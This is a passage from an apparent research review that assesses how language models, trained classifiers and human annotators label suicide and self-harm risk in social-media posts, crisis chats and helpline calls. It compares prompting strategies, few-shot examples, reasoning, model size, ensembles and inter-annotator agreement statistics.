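Krishnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to "clinical framing", meaning a prompt that defines each level by clinical criteria and names the distinctions a clinician would weigh. Macro F1 was 42% higher with Claude Haiku than with the endpoint, whereas adding examples, reasoning steps or voting among models brought no comparable gain. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, as they partly acknowledge.

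The endpoint and the language models differ in much more than the prompt. The endpoint's scores measure confidence, not severity, and Krishnan and colleagues converted them to a severity scale using cut-offs chosen by eye. Better cut-offs might have raised the endpoint's results, although its scores for neighbouring levels overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them cleanly. The endpoint was also the only system that had no information about the four levels. The language models read the definitions, and the classifiers the team trained learned from labelled posts. One of these classifiers, which used a language model pre-trained on mental-health forums, reached a macro F1 of 0.487 without a prompt, almost the same as GPT-4o mini.

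A fairer test would give the same language model a prompt that names the scale and its levels without defining them, but nobody ran that test on these posts. The team tried three versions of the prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with macro F1 scores of 0.508, 0.512 and 0.526. All three contained the full definitions, so the small differences show only that adding advice to the definitions changes little. The prompt also pairs four short phrases with their correct labels, so it isn't strictly zero-shot, and any benefit from the phrases can't be separated from the benefit of the definitions. The psychiatrist who wrote the prompt also labelled the posts, so part of the prompt's advantage may be that it conveys how one person distinguishes the levels.

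Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether adding definitions to category names helps. In the Korean study by Park and colleagues, detailed definitions helped GPT-3.5 but general ones did not. *SCRIBE* (2026), in an unrelated field, had language models score language for properties such as motion. Replacing a property's definition with its name alone worsened the results more than any other change to the prompt. However, the review *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) cites research in which detailed definitions sometimes made results worse. An operator would therefore have to test its own definitions against a prompt that gives only the category names.

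The closest comparison on suicide severity is *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025). Its plainer prompt listed the six questions of the C-SSRS screening form, numbered from 1 to 6 in order of severity, and added 0 for posts unrelated to suicide. The model had to consider each question before giving a number. A team that included psychologists and two trained C-SSRS assessors had labelled 1,200 r/SuicideWatch posts on the same scale by majority vote.

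The study tested five models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral's Pixtral Large and a version of Meta's LLaMA. They chose the exact level for 60% to 73% of posts. Their weighted kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.88, well above Claude Haiku's 0.696, even though they were older and did not have a psychiatrist's custom prompt.

The type of text probably accounts for much of the difference between 0.70 and 0.88, so these scores don't show that the six questions make a better prompt. Patil and colleagues kept only posts of fewer than 128 words, and some had nothing to do with suicide, such as a cheerful message of thanks to Reddit that all five models rated 0. Easy cases like this at the bottom of a scale raise kappa. Krishnan and colleagues' second set also had short texts and many harmless sentences, and there the prompted models scored 0.80 to 0.90, about the same as in Patil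 and colleagues' study, even though the prompts were quite different.

Both studies found that a general model given a definition of each level can put texts in roughly the right order. They don't show how much this depends on clinical wording, because the six questions are also clinically worded. The Reddit benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model can find suicidal posts among ordinary ones, because every post came from a crisis forum and even the posts at the lowest level are about suicide.

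### Two choices or four

The remaining two studies in this group suggest that a model may be much better at deciding whether to act than at assigning a risk level. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, had GPT-4o mini write journal entries like those patients type into a mental-health app. Clinicians discarded any that did not seem human enough. Five other clinicians then rated 125 entries as no, low, moderate or high risk, using their own judgement instead of a set protocol. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance).

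Five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o rated the same entries in the role of a clinician. Their combined rating matched the clinicians' consensus level on 65.6% of entries. When Holley and colleagues merged the levels into "intervene" (moderate or high) and "do not intervene" (none or low), agreement rose to 92%, with a recall of 94% and a specificity of 91%. The combined rating differed from the consensus on 43 entries, but only 10 of those differences would have changed the decision to intervene or not.

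Most of the excess was at the bottom of the scale. The clinicians rated 55 entries as no risk and 20 as low risk, while the models rated 31 as no risk and 40 as low risk. The models seem to have treated ordinary unhappiness as a faint sign of suicidal thinking. This makes little difference if both levels lead to the same action, but it matters to a service that offers every low-risk patient a follow-up.

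These results probably overstate how well the models distinguish severity. A language model wrote the entries to be mild, moderate or severe, and the models tested on them were that same model and others from the same company. On Krishnan and colleagues' real posts, the best F1 for any two-way split was 0.86, and the all-severe program shows that much of that score requires no ability to tell posts apart.

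Results were far worse on real crisis chats. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, on 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. All the writers were female and at least 14 years old. Four of the service's counsellors checked each history for 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness, a recent loss or a suicide plan. Five of the factors count triple, and the total determines the risk level. The sample had 25 histories at each level.

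| Risk level | Agreement among counsellors (alpha) | Model's recall, zero-shot | Model's recall, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| High | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Very high | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model's figures come from its most consistent setting.

Without examples, the model missed about 19 in 20 of the histories at each of the top two risk levels, and it rated about half of the histories that were above low risk as low risk. The scoring method helps explain these errors, because a missed suicide plan takes three points off the total and a few misses can move a person down a level or two. The zero-shot model detected only 4% of these plans. Thomas and colleagues also found a case in which the model recorded that a young person had a plan for suicide but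 no current suicidal thoughts. A plan implies such thoughts, but a model that answers 16 questions separately can easily give contradictory answers.

Examples in the prompt raised recall considerably at the upper levels, but balanced accuracy at moderate risk was still 0.54, little better than guessing. The model received no more than five extracts from each history at a time, and some histories ran to thousands of messages, so the search for relevant passages may have caused part of the failure. Mixtral is also very old, and the checklist measures accumulated risk factors instead of the severity of someone's thoughts. The study is a strong warning about one cheap configuration, but we can't infer much from it about how a current model would do with the full conversation.

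### Why milder thoughts are hard to place

In Krishnan and colleagues' benchmark, ideation was the hardest level for every method. The endpoint and the prompted models had F1 scores from 0.154 to 0.324 on it, and the classifiers trained on word counts never predicted it. Rarity doesn't seem to be the main reason, although with only 54 posts a few errors change the score noticeably, and a rare class tends to have low precision.

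*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) studied 383 calls to Lebanon's national helpline, during which operators had recorded the C-SSRS items. The researchers asked models to judge from the transcripts whether the caller had a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts and, separately, whether the caller had suicidal thoughts that involved a method, intent or a plan. About 52% of calls were positive for the first question and 30% for the second.

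Llama 3.3 70B, working zero-shot from an English translation, found 15 of 39 calls with milder thoughts and 11 of 18 with more severe ones. Training on the helpline's own calls improved both results a great deal, but the best macro F1 was still higher for severe thoughts (85.0) than for milder ones (78.7). An Arabic-centred model found no severe calls zero-shot. The exact figures are imprecise because the test had only 18 severe calls, so each one changes recall by more than five points. Still, if rarity alone determined the results, severe thoughts would have had the lower scores, because fewer calls contained them.

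Ma and colleagues' explanation is that people talk about a method or plan directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like general distress. Results on other tasks are consistent with this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), language models rated chatbots' replies to simulated users and agreed with clinicians more closely when the user was at imminent risk than at lower risk. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with people's own ratings of how much danger they had once been in. The models matched 80% and 78% of the ratings for suicide and self-harm, slightly less than for partner violence or substance misuse, even though they were reading tidy case summaries.

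Severe levels are also hard to tell apart. Patil and colleagues' models often confused thoughts that included intent with thoughts that didn't, and plans with attempts. One post's writer had attempted suicide the year before and was thinking of trying again. Three models gave the post the top score, but Gemini and LLaMA gave it 4 and 5 because they detected no current preparation. The scale's last question, however, also covers past attempts.

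Most of the errors in that study were between neighbouring levels, and Claude Haiku was within one level on 89% of Krishnan and colleagues' posts. This is better than random error, but one level can separate a follow-up appointment from an urgent evaluation. Weighted kappa gives the same minimum penalty to a slip from behaviour to ideation as to one from ideation to indicator. A service that plans to act on the labels should also check recall at each boundary where its response changes.

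At the lower boundary, the Lebanese operators had an advantage over any classifier of public posts, because they could ask callers which kind of thoughts they had.

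## What examples, added reasoning and larger models change

Unlike the Lebanese operators, a platform usually can't ask the writer of a post what they meant. But it can put labelled examples in the prompt, have the model reason before it answers, use a larger model, or combine several models. On self-harm text, the gains from these changes have been uneven, and some changes have made the labels worse.

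### How examples act

Labelled examples, given to the model alongside the policy, can show where a boundary lies when the policy describes it only in words. For instance, a policy may separate general distress from suicidal thoughts, and two short posts, one from each category, show how much despair a post must express to count as suicidal thoughts. The zero-shot prompts that Bloom and colleagues tried blurred this boundary.

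Examples can also change how readily a model flags text, and a single summary score can hide this effect. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) had three models classify young adult psychiatric patients in Seoul as being at high or lower risk of suicide, based on sentences the patients had completed about themselves. The reference labels came from the patients' answers to a questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, which put 412 of 882 patients at high risk. The few-shot prompt included four labelled examples, two from each group.

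The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen high-risk patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lower-risk one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. These models answered only 1 or 0, so their AUROC is the average of recall and specificity.

| Model | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, four examples | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, four examples |
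|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.723 | 0.734 | 0.721 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.635 | 0.704 | 0.654 | 0.700 |

Examples made almost no difference to two of the models but raised the AUROC of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, by 0.069. Based on its AUROC and accuracy, GPT-3.5 Turbo found only about 35% of the high-risk patients without examples and about 76% with them, while its specificity fell from about 0.92 to 0.64. So the examples mostly made the model more likely to label any patient high-risk, though they also somewhat improved how well it separated high-risk patients from the rest.

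It is hard to predict which way such a shift will go. Lho and colleagues ran the same test for depression, again with two examples from each group. By the same arithmetic, adding the examples lowered the share of patients GPT-4o labelled depressed from about 80% to 62%, but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from about 52% to 75%. An operator therefore has to check recall and specificity separately after adding examples. Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in crisis chats between the upper risk levels and the lowest.

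### How many examples, and which

In preliminary tests, Lho and colleagues found that two examples per group worked better than one and that more than two added nothing. Krishnan and colleagues, using psychiatrist-rated Reddit posts, found that longer lists of examples helped. They set aside 64 posts as examples, 16 from each severity level, and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 452. Going from no examples to 32 raised weighted kappa from 0.698 to 0.769 and accuracy from 0.597 to 0.648, or about 23 more posts rated correctly. The average error fell from 0.53 levels to 0.44. Using all 64 examples brought no further improvement.

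Macro F1 rose only from 0.555 to 0.567 at most, so the newly correct labels were probably in the severity levels with more posts and not among the 38 remaining ideation posts. The examples helped the model rank posts by severity, but there is little sign that they fixed its trouble recognising milder thoughts.

The gain in kappa is probably real but modest. On all 516 posts, the 95% interval for the zero-shot kappa ran from 0.635 to 0.748, just below the 0.769 reached with examples. But the team chose the best number of examples using the same posts it used for scoring, which slightly inflates the result. The same psychiatrist also labelled both the examples and the test posts, so the model may have learned that psychiatrist's habits. That would suit a platform that wants its policy applied its own way, but it wouldn't necessarily bring the labels closer to another clinician's.

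Good examples are hard to choose. Nikmehr, Bilbao-Jayo and colleagues, in *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Social Media Using Large Language Models*, tried few-shot prompts but went back to zero-shot ones because they struggled to find examples that represented each class without causing errors. If every example of a violation is long and desperate, a model may learn that short, flat messages are safe. Real posts also raise a privacy problem. Krishnan and colleagues did not publish their examples because anyone could search for the wording and find the author. An operator can paraphrase posts or write new ones, but these may be tidier than what users write.

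### Retrieving similar decided cases

A system can look up past decisions on similar posts instead of using the same examples for every post. *Case as Judge*, from November 2026, has the best recent figures on this. The task was to grade posts from the Chinese platform RedNote on four levels of hostility between men and women. The paper's own system grades each post by a vote among the retrieved cases, but one of its comparison methods puts those cases in the prompt of a general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

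Retrieved examples raised the model's average recall across the four levels from about 50% to 65%. The researchers then added exemptions to the policy that changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts, but they didn't update the stored examples. Average recall fell to about 54% with examples and 46% with the zero-shot prompt. The outdated examples still helped, but the gain shrank from about 15 points to about 8. The voting system, whose staff had relabelled the affected cases, lost only about one point.

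None of this involved self-harm. The study also didn't test self-harm on its second dataset, which covered sexual, hateful, violent and shocking content. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a system that uses retrieval to detect suicidal tendencies in social media posts, but gives no results for it.

Searching for similar text is likely to cause extra trouble with self-harm, because it will tend to return a joke about dying alongside a sincere post in nearly the same words, and the two need opposite labels. *Case as Judge* partly addresses this by requiring stored cases whose risk is only implicit to match more closely. It also sends a post to human review if no stored case is similar enough, which seems a sensible default for a coded or unusual disclosure.

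Recall also depends on the mix of stored cases. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 77% to 51%. That result comes from the voting system, but a prompt filled with retrieved examples could have the same bias. Self-harm collections are likely to be unbalanced because violations are rare and disclosures are common.

### Reasoning before the answer

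Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write out its reasoning before it gives a label. Krishnan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 work through four questions: whether the post was about the writer or someone else, whether any suicidal thoughts were passive or active, whether there was a plan, access to means or urgency, and whether there was evidence of an attempt. It sounds like what a careful clinician would do. On the Reddit posts, it made the labels much worse:

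| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, macro F1 | 0.562 | 0.435 |
| Reddit posts, weighted kappa | 0.696 | 0.468 |
| Short sentences, accuracy | 0.721 | 0.765 |
| Short sentences, weighted kappa | 0.878 | 0.830 |

The drop on the Reddit posts is well outside sampling noise. Reasoning also tripled the cost and took about nine times as long.

On the 405 short sentences, reasoning put about 18 more sentences at exactly the right level, but weighted kappa fell, so Krishnan and colleagues are only half right that the trend reverses there. Kappa fell because some of the remaining errors were larger. Wrong labels were off by about 1.2 levels on average with reasoning, while nearly all were off by just one level without it. A service worried about a goodbye message being placed in the lowest level might reasonably prefer the labels given without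 reasoning.

They suggest that a model drifts from the definitions when it reasons about a long, messy story, and is less likely to do so with a single clear sentence. This is plausible, since a long post usually contains something that could support a "yes" to each of the four questions. But they compared only two kinds of text and say they can't be certain that length and style caused the difference. Reasoning also wasn't the only thing that changed, because the reasoning prompt explicitly mentioned past attempts and the ordinary prompt did not.

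GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, loosely fits the same pattern. It did best on the short sentences, but its macro F1 of 0.505 on the Reddit posts was unremarkable. Nobody ran it with reasoning switched off, so the effect of reasoning can't be measured from its results.

### Larger and newer models

On the Reddit benchmark, larger models scored little or no better than smaller ones. GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.509 and GPT-4o mini reached 0.489, a difference well within the margin of error, though GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much per post. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520, below the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

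Size matters more among small models. Nikmehr and colleagues compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 172 Reddit posts found by searching for suicide-related phrases. The models had to separate posts by people considering suicide from all others, including posts about past attempts or about someone else. With the better prompt, both versions found all 82 suicidal posts, but the smaller one also wrongly flagged about 64 of the other 90, and the larger one about 38. The larger model did worse when the question was only whether a post had anything to do with suicide. It called nearly every post related, and its accuracy was 85%, compared with 90% for the smaller model.

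The widest comparison is a 2026 preprint by Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, *Evaluating the effect of mental health fine-tuning...* According to Krishnan and colleagues' summary, it tested 127 open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters on three sets of artificial items reviewed by psychiatrists, including one for detecting suicidal ideation. Newer models, larger models and those with general training in following instructions did better. Krishnan and colleagues argue that this is compatible with their own finding because much of the difference over such a wide range comes from whether a model can do the task at all, and every model they tested already could.

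Larger models also get worse at classification in long conversations. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, at different depths in therapy transcripts and artificial conversations. 49 models and eight clinicians then classified the statements. Larger and newer models scored higher, but F1 fell with depth in every model family. The clinicians' F1 stayed at 0.86 whether the statement came at the start or after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns.

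Repeating the classification instructions was much cheaper and recovered most of the loss. Among the twelve strongest models, it raised median F1 in the therapy transcripts by 0.12, nearly back to its starting level. An operator whose classifier loses accuracy in long chats should probably try this before buying a larger model.

### Training on mental-health text

In the 127-model comparison, versions tuned for mental health, medicine or safety had no reliable advantage on suicide over the models they were built on.

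Results differ for older, smaller models. *MentalMARBERT* (2026) reviews work on MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, two compact models that were trained further on Reddit forums about depression, anxiety and suicide. After additional training on each task, they beat general models of the same type on most of eight benchmarks, and on each of the two suicide datasets, one or the other scored highest. But *SynSym* (2026) found only minor differences between general and specialised models of this kind at identifying psychiatric symptoms.

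Extra training on forum posts may help compact models more because they start with limited knowledge of how people write about distress. A large general model has probably already been trained on a great deal of such writing, so extra training adds less. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

### Combining several models

Krishnan and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 vote on each Reddit post, with ties going to the more severe level. The vote reached a macro F1 of 0.542 and a kappa of 0.657, both lower than Claude Haiku's scores alone. Two schemes that added the moderation endpoint's scores and a profile of risk factors did even worse.

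The voters' individual accuracy explains why. Claude Haiku was right on 59% of posts, Gemini on 51% and GPT-4o mini on 49%. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right on about 55% of posts, and the vote was right on 56%. Voting works when the voters are about equally good and make different mistakes, but here two weaker models could outvote the best one.

An October 2026 study did get a gain by combining models, with weights in place of equal votes. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, sorted 60,889 Reddit and Twitter posts into nine categories, including depression, anxiety, autism, "normal" and suicidal ideation. They trained a conventional classifier on word frequencies and symptom vocabulary, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same posts, and mixed the two:

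| System | Overall accuracy | Suicidal-ideation posts missed (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 58.7% | 650 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 88.6% | 181 |
| Conventional classifier | 91.9% | 40 |
| Classifier and fine-tuned model combined | 93.8% | 37 |

In the combined system, each category c gets the score

score(c) = (1 − w) × P(c) + w × V(c)

where P(c) is the classifier's probability for the category, V(c) is 1 for the language model's choice and 0 for all others, and w is the language model's weight. Suppose the classifier gives the correct category a probability p and the language model picks a wrong one. In the worst case, all the classifier's remaining probability also sits on that wrong category. The combination is then still right if

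(1 − w) × p > (1 − w) × (1 − p) + w, or equivalently w < 1 − 1/(2p)

At the classifier's average confidence in such cases, 0.893, the limit is a weight of 0.44. A weight of 0.40 worked best on the team's validation data. Above 0.5, the language model's choice always wins, so the classifier has no effect.

Combining the classifier with the prompted model gave higher overall accuracy than either alone, but most of the gain over the classifier was on attention-deficit disorder. For suicidal ideation, the combination missed three fewer posts out of 2,000 than the classifier alone, which could easily be chance. Kallstenius and colleagues highlight a 17.6-fold reduction in missed suicidal posts compared with the prompted model, but nearly all of that reduction came from training on labelled data.

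The labels are an even stronger reason for caution, because a post usually counted as suicidal ideation based on the forum it came from, and no clinician had read it. A classifier can score 98% by learning how people write in that forum. The prompted model couldn't learn this, and it was marked wrong whenever it called a despairing post "depression". The researchers acknowledge that the figures measure how well a system separates online communities, and that posts by the same author may have appeared in both the training and test data.

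### Whether to add examples, rewrite the policy or train

An operator can take a batch of the model's mistakes and have two people who know the policy relabel them using only the policy's text. If the two disagree, the policy is unclear. The operator should then fix the wording before adding examples, because examples would settle only the cases they resemble. Rewriting the policy can help a lot even without examples, as Park and colleagues' detailed subcategories did for GPT-3.5.

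If the two people agree but the model keeps labelling posts differently, examples are the better remedy. They should resemble the platform's own posts, cover every label, and include pairs that look alike but need different labels, such as a joke and a sincere post with the same key phrase. Two per label is a reasonable start, and the Reddit results suggest trying more when the labels form a severity scale. The operator needs a separate set of labelled posts to measure the examples' effect, because they can improve recall at one level while reducing it at another.

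Training a classifier makes most sense when the policy is stable, the volume is high and there are many consistent labels. The number of labels needed varies. Krishnan and colleagues trained on about 400 posts at a time, and their best classifier only matched GPT-4o mini on macro F1. With texts from about 700 patients, Lho and colleagues' trained classifiers were no more accurate on suicide risk than GPT-4o without examples. Kallstenius and colleagues had 42,622 training posts and easily beat a prompted model, but their labels were much weaker. Ma and colleagues needed only a few hundred helpline calls to beat a zero-shot model.

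Generated training text can make up for some of the shortage. *SynSym* trained classifiers only on generated descriptions of symptoms, and they did about as well as those trained on real posts. Adding real posts improved them further, except for recall on a dataset full of figurative language. *SynSym* had deliberately kept such language out of the generated text, which is a serious gap for self-harm.

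The prompt still matters after a model is trained. Kallstenius and colleagues first tested their fine-tuned GPT-4o mini with a prompt that asked for letter codes, although they had trained it to answer with category names. That mismatch alone lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

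## How reliable the human labels are

A model's score on a labelling test is how often it agrees with particular people who followed particular instructions. Those instructions alone can determine which answer counts as correct. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, told annotators never to lower a rating. If someone wrote on Monday that they were going to kill themselves and on Thursday that they had decided not to, the annotators had to rate that person at severe risk. A model that lowered its rating because of Thursday's post would be marked wrong, although a crisis worker deciding whom to call that night might prefer its answer.

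People also disagree when they follow the same instructions. A classifier's score then depends on whose labels the researchers chose or how they combined them.

### Why 98% agreement can be poor

In this invented example, two reviewers label 1,000 posts from ordinary traffic and another 1,000 from a balanced sample:

| | Ordinary traffic | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first reviewer flags | 10 | 10 |
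| Only the second reviewer flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 970 | 490 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In ordinary traffic, each reviewer flags 2% of posts. The two reviewers agree on 98% of posts, mainly because both leave nearly everything unflagged. Of the 30 posts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged 10. If they flagged posts independently, they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of posts, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49.

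This happens in real data too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets for both scams and adult content, but average kappa across languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the items are positive. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues. They agreed on 78% to 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, probably because most of the dialogues were harmful.

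A raw percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered half of the items undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, and a less even split would lower it. The clinicians were also rating chatbots' replies rather than labelling what users wrote.

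Low agreement among human reviewers limits how well any model can score against their labels. Suppose the first reviewer's flags in ordinary traffic become the reference labels, and the second reviewer's flags are scored against them as a model's would be. The second reviewer finds 10 of 20 violations and is right in 10 of 20 flags, for an F1 of 0.50. A model with that score would seem poor even though it did as well as a trained reviewer.

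*Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) compares the agreement between two human coders with the agreement between a model and each coder, using six categories of tweet. The coders had a kappa of 0.70 with each other, and BERT, an older and much smaller language model, had 0.60 with one coder and 0.63 with the other. Without the "irrelevant" category, the figures rose to 0.85 for the coders and about 0.80 for the model. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a tweet was relevant at all, which a live classifier also has to decide.

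### Experts, crowdworkers and moderators

The highest agreement figures for self-harm come from a small sample. Krishnan and colleagues had three psychiatrists, including the one who wrote their severity scale, independently rate 20 of the 516 Reddit posts. Weighted kappa for each pair was between 0.938 and 0.957, and each pair disagreed on two or three posts, always by one level. The other two psychiatrists had no training session or practice items, so their agreement is good evidence that the written scale makes sense to someone who didn't help write it.

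Seventeen matches out of 20 is weak evidence about the whole benchmark, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The three psychiatrists all came from the same hospital department and may share habits of judgement. Only one person labelled the other 496 posts.

Larger studies report lower but still fairly good agreement. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), four psychiatrists labelled Reddit users on a similar scale. Their agreement as a group (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.69 when they judged a user's posts as a whole and 0.76 when they judged posts one at a time. The two medical professionals who labelled the Korean benchmark by Park and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.77 after a second round of annotation.

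Shing and colleagues compared experts with crowdworkers. Four specialists in suicide risk assessment rated 245 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch, and their average pairwise alpha was 0.81. Crowdworkers, who rated a larger set of 865 people, reached only 0.55, even though they had detailed instructions and had already passed a test on seven clear cases. On the 245 people whom both groups rated, the crowd's consensus compared with the experts' as follows:

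| Experts' rating | Crowd rated lower | Crowd agreed | Crowd rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk (36) | – | 29 | 7 |
| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| Moderate (115) | 17 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 10 | 34 | – |

The crowd matched the experts on half of the people. Shing and colleagues say the crowd mostly erred on the side of caution, and it overestimated risk about twice as often as it underestimated it. But it gave a lower rating to 10 of the 44 people the experts rated at severe risk, including one it rated at no risk. A benchmark that uses crowd labels would count a model's correct labels for those ten people as errors.

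Detailed instructions may also have helped the experts. The two who received them had an alpha of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the two who received short instructions. But there was only one pair in each group, and agreement across the pairs was between 0.80 and 0.83, so the gap may come from the individuals rather than the instructions.

There is less evidence about working moderators, and it is less direct. *Transfer Learning for Risk Classification of Social Media Posts* reports a kappa of 0.71 for urgency labels on posts from ReachOut, an Australian support forum for young people. However, the three labellers were the organisers of a research competition. They had first agreed on labels for about 200 posts together, and before measuring agreement they left out 22 posts that at least one of them considered ambiguous.

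Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, ran a triage algorithm on four years of old ReachOut messages whose moderators had never seen its rankings. The moderators had replied to 81% of the messages that the algorithm ranked "crisis", 76% of those it ranked "red", 65% of "amber" and 34% of "green". Milne and colleagues consider this a high level of agreement. Reply rates did fall with the ranked urgency, but a reply doesn't reliably show how urgent the moderator thought a message was, because a moderator might answer a harmless post to be friendly or leave an urgent one to a trainee.

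*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared rudeness labels given to Bluesky posts by the platform's moderation service and two researchers. Each pair agreed on between 83% and 92% of posts, which are again raw percentages.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) scored Pinterest's human reviewers and its model against the same expert labels. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5%, in relative terms. Pinterest keeps the underlying scores and the names of the policy areas confidential, so it is unclear whether self-harm was one of the areas tested.

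### Circular reference labels

Reference labels are a good check on a model only if they are independent of it. In Krishnan and colleagues' benchmark, one psychiatrist wrote the severity scale, the labels and the prompt. The psychiatrist finished the scale and the prompt before labelling any posts, so the labels could not have influenced the prompt, but all three still reflect one person's judgement. Krishnan and colleagues say a clean test would need a second clinical team to write its own scale and label the posts independently. They would add this before testing more models.

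In Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study of mental health crises, GPT-4o mini supplied the labels for the 2,046 test messages. The team chose it for its agreement with the four experts, who were all team members. It labelled each message three times, and the team kept the most common label, dropping two messages that had received three different ones.

The three GPT-4o mini runs agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. Like CoPE's 0.9 agreement rule, this measures whether a machine's labels are consistent, so a model could score well by giving the same wrong answer three times. GPT-4o mini agreed much more with one expert (0.78) than with another (0.54), while no two experts had agreement above 0.59. Its labels may reflect one expert's reading more than a consensus.

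GPT-4o mini was also one of the five chatbots that replied to the messages, and it graded all the replies. Its label for a message determined which grading criteria applied, so if it mistakenly labelled a message "no crisis", it would grade the reply by the standards for ordinary conversation. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, since it rated a markedly higher share of them unsafe than of the best models' replies. On a sample that two people had also graded, its grades differed from theirs by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, while the two people's grades differed by 0.46.

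Disagreement between the experts is probably a smaller problem for self-harm than the overall figures suggest, because most of it concerned anxiety. When one expert chose an anxiety crisis, another chose "no crisis" about half the time. The experts rarely confused suicidal ideation or self-harm with anything else.

Circularity can also arise when a model chooses which posts people label. Majumdar and colleagues judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were real violations. A team that reviewed only the moderated posts would conclude that the system worked well. It would never see the violations Bluesky had missed, which turned up only in the random sample.

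But purely random samples contain few violations, so Dobi and colleagues use a risk score to make suspicious posts more likely to enter the sample. They then weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a high-scoring post had a 1 in 10 chance and a low-scoring one had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the first stands for 10 posts and the second for 1,000. A single violation among the low-scoring posts therefore greatly raises the estimate of missed content. At Pinterest, this method increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone.

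The correction works only if every post has some chance of selection, so it can't repair a sample found by keyword search.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Many teams treat disagreement between annotators as error and try to remove it. In *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack*, two annotators with training in psychology labelled each Reddit post, and a more experienced "super-annotator" settled their disagreements. The team gave extra training to annotators who fell behind and revised the guidelines at every stage. It also acknowledged that an overruled annotator might have been right.

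This approach works best when the question is concrete. The two raters in *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts* always agreed on whether the writer of a post was dependent on alcohol, but agreed only 78% of the time on whether the writer explicitly mentioned symptoms or a diagnosis other than suicidality. Practice doesn't always produce high agreement. The three assessors in *DepreSym* (2023), one from psychology and two from computer science, looked for signs of depression in sentences. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.32 at first and 0.60 over the whole project, below the usual minimum of 0.667.

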